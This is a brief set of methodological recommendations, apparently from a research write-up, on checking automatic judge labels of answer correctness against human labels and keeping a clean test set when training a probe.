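- Write down what counts as wrong before labelling anything, including extra details, partly right answers and refusals, and put the same rules in the judge's prompt.
- Have two people label a few hundred answers from the models and datasets in the study, and report how often they agree. With 200 answers, an error rate of 10% in the automatic labels has a standard error of about two points.
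- Report how many right answers the automatic labels reject and how many wrong ones they accept, since a single agreement figure hides which way the errors go.
- Use human labels for the final test, or at least a judge unrelated to the one that labelled the training data.
- Score a classifier that uses only the answer's length and form against the same labels.
- Report the number of right answers, wrong answers, refusals and discarded answers for each dataset.

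Researchers with a limited budget for human labels should spend it on the test set. More training data can offset random label errors, and a clean test set will show whether the probe has learned systematic ones.
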